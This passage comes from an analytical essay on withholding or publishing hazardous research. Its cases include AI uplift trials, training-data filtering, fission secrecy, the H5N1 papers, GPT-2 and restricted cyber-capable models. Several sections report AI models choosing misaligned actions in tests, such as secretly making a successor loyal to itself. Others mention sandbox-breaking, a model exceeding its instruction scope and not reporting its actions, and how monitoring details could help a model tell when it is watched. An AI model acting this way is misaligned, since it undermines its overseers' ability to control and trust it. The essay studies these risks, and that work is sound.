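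These experiments provide the least evidence about skilled attackers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, people with moderate skill gain most from a publication, but Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded them. Someone with training can notice that a model's answer is wrong and ask a better question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, says experts still disagree about whether AI mainly enables beginners or makes people with existing expertise more efficient. The Anthropic trial with 30 experts helps little here because it used models that are now more than two years old. GovAI's note calls for pilot studies of expert uplift but says they will probably be much harder to design. Researchers would have to find a task that experts can't already do but could do with help, and then recruit enough experts to measure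 the difference.

### Removing hazardous text from training data

It is easier to run a controlled experiment on what a model has read than on what a person has. Researchers can train two models from scratch in the same way, but leave certain documents out of one model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology text that might be useful for weapons.

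Their filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words and cleared the rest, more than 90% of the collection. A small AI model could then classify the flagged documents to determine which to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9.4% of documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

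To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless facts. The original set was a poor measure, since anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and also ran a version where the model couldn't compare the options. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense.

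O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous topics. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This matters for open-weight models because anyone can train them further. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps isn't a lot, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands.

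Good training text may be harder to get. The documents and questions used in the experiment cost their makers over $200,000 to prepare, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly dangerous collection to be even harder to assemble. A well-chosen collection can therefore help an attacker a great deal even if each document in it is already public. The researcher's file of harmful answers would likewise save someone the work of collecting them.

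A filtered model could still answer correctly when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics prevented this, until the attackers combined the passage with further training. Many AI systems can now search the web, so a model that never learned a fact may still look it up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could have run the same search, in which case the model adds little.

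The experiment shows that including certain text in training data can make a large difference to what a model learns. However, it used small models that couldn't hold a conversation, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of whether anyone could build something. It also doesn't show that the text should have stayed unpublished. The documents were removed only from the training data, and doctors and biologists could still read them in libraries and on websites. For hazards that come mainly from AI systems, filtering training data is a real alternative to withholding publication, but it depends on developers being willing to filter, and a publisher can't make them do it.

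### Whether writing about misaligned AI makes models worse

Some people worry that the bad actor who learns from safety research will be an AI model. Models' training data includes papers on how an AI might deceive its developers or resist being switched off, along with novels and news stories on the same theme. A model trained on many accounts of treacherous AI assistants might learn that people expect AI assistants to be treacherous.

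*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text after a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the documents. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. These added documents made up about 1% of the text.

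The models then answered 4,174 questions that another AI model had written from safety articles and textbooks. In each one, the model chose between an action that fits its developers' intentions and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The extra documents covered only the scenarios from the articles, so the textbook questions test whether the documents' effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

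| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus accounts of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus accounts of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI does seem to affect its answers, but the bad examples had a small effect. Tice and colleagues prepared about 2,800 documents for each article question, far more than safety researchers are likely to write about any one scenario, and the score rose by six points on those questions and not at all on the textbook questions. On the article questions, the first and third models scored close to 50%, which is what a model choosing at random would score. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

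The 14-point difference between the first two rows is better evidence for the worry. But the filter also removed science fiction and ordinary news about AI, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from papers like the researcher's.

Before releasing a model, developers normally train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model that had been trained on the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though some ways of adding such text gave worse results after the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

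These results come from small models answering one question at a time. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the differences between versions could be due to chance. Choosing between two actions is also very different from carrying one out. The further training was simpler than what large companies use.

Even if the effect holds for larger models, it doesn't support keeping safety research from people, because Tice and colleagues changed only the models' training data, not what people could read. The most effective change was to add good examples without removing anything. This worked about as well as adding them to filtered text, so a developer who worries about the influence of safety papers can leave them in and add other material. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents,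 but may not work for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate into producing it.

There is a stronger case for keeping certain technical details out of training data. Tice and colleagues mention detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Filtering can remove precise facts of this kind. A researcher with such a finding could publish it with a distinctive string of characters that lets developers find the document and exclude it. Some developers would ignore the string, and a model with web access could still come across the paper. For most findings, that risk seems small compared with the harm of hiding a weakness from everyone who might fix it. The risk could be larger for the exact settings of one company's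 monitoring system, which few outsiders need to know.

### Why nobody publishes the most direct experiments

All of these studies used substitutes for the real danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives legal and ethical reasons for this. Researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often rely on "benign proxy tasks", harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

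A harmless substitute task can understate or overstate how much a model would help with a dangerous one. Participants without AI could watch the many online tutorials for common laboratory techniques. If a dangerous procedure has fewer public guides, people without AI would do worse at it, and a model that did not refuse might make more difference than the harmless task suggests. But the model may also have less information about a procedure that few people have described, and most companies train their models to refuse such requests.

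Governments may have better evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relevant data is often classified, particularly on how states use AI, and developers publish their own results in varying detail or withhold them as sensitive. This could bias the public record, since results that show serious danger are more likely to stay secret than reassuring ones. If ten groups ran such trials and the three that found a large effect didn't publish, outsiders would see seven papers reporting little or no danger. A published finding of no effect is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although outsiders can't tell how much weaker.

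Zhang and colleagues did publish a large effect, so the bias isn't total. They acknowledged that their paper might be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since readers learn from it that AI can replace some expertise. They argued that hiding this would hold back work on safeguards, and left out any detail that could help someone carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues asked a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing, and the board approved publication. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back the dataset of filtered training text.

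## Cases in which results were withheld or delayed

Hong, Zhang, O'Brien and their colleagues had to decide what to withhold before anyone could know whether it mattered. The consequences of earlier decisions like this have had more time to appear. One of the best-documented cases is from 1939, when a few physicists tried to stop their field from publishing on nuclear fission.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

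Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany to escape the Nazis, had worried about the subject since 1933, when it occurred to him that a nuclear reaction might keep itself going if each particle that went in caused two to come out. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that researchers in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought, correctly, that the reactions he had in mind wouldn't work, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

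In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if the splitting atoms released enough new neutrons, and nobody yet knew whether they did. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

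By mid-March 1939, experiments at Columbia had shown that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's view, and he asked the journal to delay publication.

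Szilard and his friends tried to recruit everyone else who might have similar results. Under their plan, authors would send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington laboratory doing related work promised support. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

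The plan also needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one doing this experiment. The team had just published the finding that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Szilard had written to Joliot in early February to say that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable came for weeks, and the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard but had not mentioned secrecy.

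When the French finally received a telegraphed request to hold back further results, Joliot refused. He believed in open exchange among scientists. He also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as he knew, had only two promoters, both refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, and privately circulated papers would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The French also thought the secret was already public, because an American news release had confused a harmless result from Washington with theirs. Szilard explained the mistake the next day, but Joliot still published.

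Not all of these reasons were about principle. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, reproduced by Atomic Archive, mentions only the publication of one letter as the apparent reason for the refusal. A better-organised request might have succeeded, though nobody can know.

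Joliot's answer ended the attempt. Szilard had argued that the Americans should stay silent anyway, because they would then know Joliot's results while he didn't know theirs, and he would have to agree to secrecy. Fermi had agreed to let George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, decide, and Pegram concluded that secrecy was hopeless. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain one of them warned the government, and in Germany three wrote to government ministries. Both countries then began official research. The French paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

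Only two groups, the French and Fermi's, were doing this kind of experiment, but both believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. Without them, the result would have taken much longer to come out than they assumed. Two groups were still enough to make the plan to withhold results fail, because either could publish without the other's consent.

### When the physicists did stop publishing

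After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld his paper containing detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor, and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names. The government committee on uranium did not act on this. An admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

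Weart writes that publishing one American measurement in 1940 might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had called secrecy hopeless a year earlier, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep it secret, which he did. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen but could never get enough of it.

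This is probably the best evidence in the episode that secrecy can work, but it depends on guessing that German scientists would have seen the American figure, trusted it over their own and built a reactor in time for it to matter. Even with a working reactor, they would have been a long way from a bomb.

The informal approach was weak because it relied on authors to recognise dangerous results. In the spring of 1940 Szilard persuaded a physicist at Princeton to delay a paper that predicted how a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published an experiment in which they had carried out the first step of that process. They hadn't noticed that their work was related to fission, and they didn't know about the other findings it could be combined with.

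Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun asking journal editors to send him any paper related to fission before printing it. His committee would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so the authors would still get credit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission, though it let harmless papers through. The physicists did this without the government, long before the United States entered the war.

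The physicists had advantages that few researchers have today. Nearly all important American physics papers went through a single journal's office, whereas someone with a finding about an AI model can now put it online in an afternoon without asking an editor. The fall of France had also persuaded people who would otherwise have objected. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

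### What Flyorov noticed

The secrecy was so complete that it attracted notice. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build an atomic bomb. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular biography, reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

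The claim that the missing papers started the Soviet bomb project is common but doubtful, because Stalin might well have begun it without Flyorov's letter. According to *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Wilson Center, a research institute that publishes Soviet documents, attributes Stalin's small programme of late 1942 and early 1943 to pressure from his own scientists as well as to intelligence reports.

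Papers published before the silence had already shown Soviet physicists that a weapon might be possible. In February 1941, V.A. Maslov urged the defence minister to organise work on military uses of atomic energy, basing his case on recent research, most of it published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Flyorov inferred from the silence that other countries were taking the idea seriously.

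Even so, his inference was correct, and he made it without any spies. He learned nothing technical, so the withheld measurements were still secret. Breit's committee could perhaps have made the silence less obvious by letting more harmless papers through, but it would then have had to judge many more borderline cases. An abrupt stop in publication reveals the most to experts, who know which papers to expect.

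### The bird-flu papers

Biologists tried to remove only the dangerous details from two papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They reported that they had produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which are commonly used as a stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

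In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals Science and Nature to publish the general conclusions of two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel them. The journals agreed to wait, but they wanted the government to create a way for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to get the full papers. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which was extended to about a year.

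The system for sharing the details never appeared. Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories and health ministries qualified, and then keep hundreds of recipients from passing the papers on. The law made this harder, because freedom-of-information rules let people request any papers the US government held, and export controls limited what researchers could send abroad. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

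Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because redaction made little sense without a way to share the omitted details. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers made the immediate risk look smaller than the board had thought, and made a stronger case that the results would help people monitoring wild viruses for dangerous changes. The government had also just adopted a new policy for overseeing risky research. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

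The redaction could have protected only part of the knowledge. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, and newspapers had reported it widely, so it was already public knowledge that such a virus was possible. In Bostrom's terms, redaction could still reduce the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Two laboratories had also reached similar results by different methods, which suggests that other skilled groups could have done so too, though an unskilled attacker could not.

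No known attack has used these papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because such attacks would be extremely rare anyway and even a small added probability could matter. The benefits of publishing are also hard to measure, since health officials monitored bird flu before 2012 and would have continued without the papers. The case does show that a promise to share the details with the right people is of little use unless a system for doing so already exists.

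### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a family of language models called GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. It released the smallest model at once, medium-sized ones in May and August, and the largest in November. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* points out that the term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security.

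In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the largest model before OpenAI had released it. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. His comparison assumes that OpenAI, like a software vendor, had something to fix in that time.

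The students showed that capable outsiders could rebuild the model within about six months, but not that a typical spammer could have. Once they put their version online, spammers no longer had to rebuild it, so the students removed much of the protection they had wanted to show was weak.

Grover's developers eventually released the whole fake-news generator because they thought attackers would find it easy to build their own and defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying a model he considered harmless. When his own team published a similar model, he accepted that such models were dangerous and gave the danger as a reason to publish, because researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

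When OpenAI released the largest model in November 2019, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Supporters of the delay could argue that it may have given people time to prepare, while critics could argue that the model may never have been very useful to criminals. Misuse is also hard to detect, because nobody counts fake reviews by the program that wrote them. The students' version had been available for more than two months by then, so the absence of visible misuse can't have been entirely due to OpenAI's restraint. People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm because much more capable text generators have become ordinary products, but OpenAI couldn't know this would happen when it had to decide in February 2019.

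### Fixing DNA screening before publishing the flaw

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for orders that could be dangerous. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft found that AI design tools exposed a weakness in this software. The team published the result in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after starting the project.

The team closely followed the steps of coordinated disclosure in computer security. It first warned the people who could act, including DNA suppliers, developers of screening software and government officials. Developers then improved their programs, and the team tested the improvements. The paper appeared only after suppliers had begun using the updated software. The new versions still missed a small share of what they should have caught, but an attacker who read the paper would learn mainly about a weakness that most suppliers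 had already reduced.

The paper explains the problem and the remedy, while a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and some of the code. Applicants must give IBBIS their identity, employer and purpose. Experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they may use the material. More hazardous material has stricter conditions. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the arrangement, and there is a procedure for relaxing the restrictions if the hazard declines. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual requirement that authors make their data available.

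The H5N1 papers lacked a system like this. This one was probably easier to build because a non-profit, rather than a government, held the material and few people outside the screening industry needed it. The team also had time because it set up the arrangement before announcing the result, whereas the flu researchers were looking for a solution after newspapers had covered their work.

It is too early to tell whether the arrangement has prevented any harm. Outsiders can't tell whether any attacker had already noticed the weakness, and a vetted user who leaked the data might never be identified. The case is most useful as evidence that a journal, several companies and a research team can agree on managed access before publication. The researcher with the flawed safety test could copy much of the arrangement on a smaller scale by getting the scoring program corrected first and asking a trusted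 organisation to hold the models' answers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

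Anthropic withheld the model but published its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and behaviour. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the card ran to 244 pages. It was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling. A bank or a hospital could use the card to decide how urgently to update its software, while an attacker who read it would learn what the model could do but still be unable to use the model.

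Anthropic had to decide separately whether to disclose the flaws the model had found. More than 99% were still unpatched, so Anthropic described only some of the patched ones. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it produces the same string. This lets Anthropic prove later what it knew in April. The physicists of 1939 wanted to send unpublished papers to journals for the same reason.

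Some of this secrecy failed early. Fortune (2026) had revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to the model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor and had found no sign that the breach went further. Neither incident put the model on the open internet, but they show that managed access can go wrong even when it is limited to about 50 organisations.

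Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected that Anthropic was advertising. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, was surprised by how little evidence came with the claim about thousands of flaws. Withholding details protects users, but outsiders then have to take the AI developer's word for why the details are dangerous.

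In its next account, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) and dated 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

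### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before other companies had similar models. By 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but repairs were slow, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. This backlog is the same problem as in the earlier example of a 90-day deadline, but much larger.

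The autumn figures on fixes can seem contradictory. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) cites Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings on 2 November. Only 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Garrity called this "a staggering failure". But in October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) had reported more than 9,300 patches.

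The two counts cover different software. The ledger lists flaws that Anthropic found by scanning open-source projects. Most of the October figures came from a survey of 33 partner organisations, which could repair their own code without waiting for a volunteer. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* puts the partners' total at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July, compared with about 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. The ledger is probably incomplete too, since Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches and Garrity counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Even so, the 9,300 patches equal only about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws. Both Anthropic and VulnCheck have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers.

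Anthropic's ledger also contains some rare evidence about independent discovery. By November it listed more than 1,650 findings, or 4.4%, as duplicates, compared with two in early September. Most of the increase may reflect a change in Anthropic's record-keeping, because so many rediscoveries in two months seems unlikely. Garrity had warned that someone else would find and fix many of the flaws if they went unrepaired for too long. If other people are finding the same flaws, some of those people could be attackers.

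Garrity found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and he inferred that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But so low a number is also consistent with the defenders' head start having worked. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of software flaws anyway, and nobody knows what they would have done with the model if Anthropic had released it in April. The 442 also don't include flaws that are still secret. The case shows that giving defenders early access can produce many repairs, but not how many attacks that prevented.

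### How the restriction on Mythos changed

The complete restriction lasted about nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Vetted organisations received Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Less than three weeks earlier, on 22 May, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. The release doesn't show whether the new safeguards are strong enough.

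A US government export-control directive also suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement linked in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The suspension had ended by 21 August, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to more security teams in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October the company replaced Glasswing with three levels of vetted access. The strictest is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight control, which Anthropic and the government vet together.

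By November Anthropic was selling two versions of a single model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. When Fable blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than for the previous version and says the safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic now restricts certain uses of the model instead of the whole model, so the restriction depends on how well a filter recognises dangerous requests.

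Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That is a little longer than the lag between closed and open models, which is roughly four months. At the rates seen so far, defenders would need longer than either estimate to fix everything that Anthropic and its partners have found.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Like Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed the capability it was withholding. It said Astra was its first model to reach the most serious level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

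Later that month OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions and on telling users what it had done. This explanation concerned the model's own behaviour, and an attacker could do little with it.

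Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model that people could have used directly to cause harm, and each published a warning about it. Releasing the models while hiding the test findings would have given attackers the capability without warning defenders. The colleague who objects to publishing the flawed safety test might cite these cases as examples of caution, but a paper about an unreliable safety test is much closer to the published warnings than to the withheld models.

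One drawback of publishing the warning was that rival developers learned such a capability was within reach. But the news had leaked before Anthropic announced anything, and 50 organisations could hardly have repaired thousands of flaws unnoticed. OpenAI might also have reached the same level just as soon without the warning.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did a fix exist? | Who else could find the result? | How long did the restriction hold? |
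|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | No | One other team, which already had it | A few weeks |
| Fission, from 1940 | No | Several countries, with difficulty | Into the war, though Soviet spies learned of the project |
| H5N1 papers | Only partly, through monitoring and vaccines | Other skilled laboratories | About five to six months |
| GPT-2 | No, although detectors helped a little | Two master's students within six months | About nine months for the largest model |
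| DNA screening | Yes, but incomplete | Other experts with similar tools | About two years for the finding; IBBIS still controls the sensitive data |
| Mythos Preview | Yes for most single flaws, but people apply fixes slowly | Rivals within 6 to 12 months, by Anthropic's estimate | About nine weeks for the class of model; unfiltered cyber use still requires vetting |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | As for Mythos Preview | Probably a few leading developers | Since September 2026 |

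Delays helped most when someone used the time to fix a problem, as the DNA suppliers did. The main exception was the fission measurements. No defence against a bomb was coming, but withholding them may have been valuable just because it kept a rival from learning one number. Restrictions were shortest when another group already had the result or the developer wanted to sell the product.

As with the Streisand effect, we can't infer from these cases how often secrecy works, because the successes mostly go unseen. Suppose that out of 100 secrets, 80 hold and 20 fail, and that historians eventually learn of 18 of the failures but only 5 of the successes. They would conclude that 78% of secrets fail, when the true figure is 20%. We know about the carbon measurement only because the war ended and the physicists kept their letters. The table would not include a laboratory that found something dangerous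 last year and told nobody, or a safety study that a government agency such as NIST, the US standards institute, finished but never released.

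## The criteria in written policies

Outsiders can't examine withheld results, but a few research groups have published their rules for deciding what to withhold. AI developers have also published rules for what their models may tell people, and these deal with much the same problem. These organizations didn't all have the same concerns.

### Research groups that keep results private

One of the strictest rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction to potentially dangerous research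 it had seen.

MIRI was trying to replace vague ideas about advanced AI with concepts clear enough to reason about, and it couldn't predict what else those concepts would make possible. It gave two mathematical examples. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so it wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful AI, and MIRI would want to spread a result like it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and MIRI was much less sure about spreading a result like that. It thought it could take a long time to find out where a given insight led.

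Much of MIRI's case is unrelated to danger, though. It wanted to spend its time on research instead of explaining half-finished ideas, which it thought few outsiders would find useful yet. Its researchers had also noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of what the researchers produced. MIRI expected the policy to make recruitment harder, reduce outside feedback and leave donors unable to judge its work.

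By 2024 MIRI was turning towards policy and outreach, and a reader of its strategy update that year welcomed the change. The 2018 rule had relied partly on MIRI's earlier choice not to pursue outreach, since an institute that isn't trying to persuade anyone loses less by keeping quiet.

Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, called for publication guidelines for all of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Kosoy argued that individual researchers shouldn't have to work out their own, and listed questions that a policy must answer. These included what determines whether a result should be published, whom a researcher can ask for advice, and whether she should show a possibly dangerous result to a small circle, and which one, or run experiments in secret, and what kind. Kosoy didn't answer the questions but suggested some considerations. A result might speed up AI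 and still be worth publishing because it makes a good outcome more likely. People usually shouldn't start work that they would have to hide. And a policy should cover extreme cases even if they are rare, because they could matter most.

A reply in the same discussion came closer to a set of criteria. It proposed judging a result on three scales:

- Progress: whether the result is clearly too little to supply something that advanced AI still lacks, might be enough, or is plausibly a full solution.
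- Concreteness: whether it is an abstract idea, an impractical method or a practical one.
- Originality: whether it combines ideas already in the field, improves on one, applies an idea from outside, or comes out of the blue.

The reply admitted that anyone using the progress scale needs a list of what advanced AI still lacks, and that such a list could itself be hazardous. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write good rules in advance, because new insights are by nature unexpected. This commenter preferred to discuss each case with a few senior people, and pointed out that a group can also publish a result without publicising it.

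Conjecture, an AI alignment company, later published a policy of the kind Kosoy had asked for. Employees mark every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with a looser group, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI starts as secret. Anyone can ask for secrecy, and the coordinator who handles such requests must justify a refusal.

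Conjecture explains the lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or about 74%. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which isn't quite right in a company where everyone learns the same habits. But it explains why the policy restricts what colleagues tell each other as well as what they tell outsiders.

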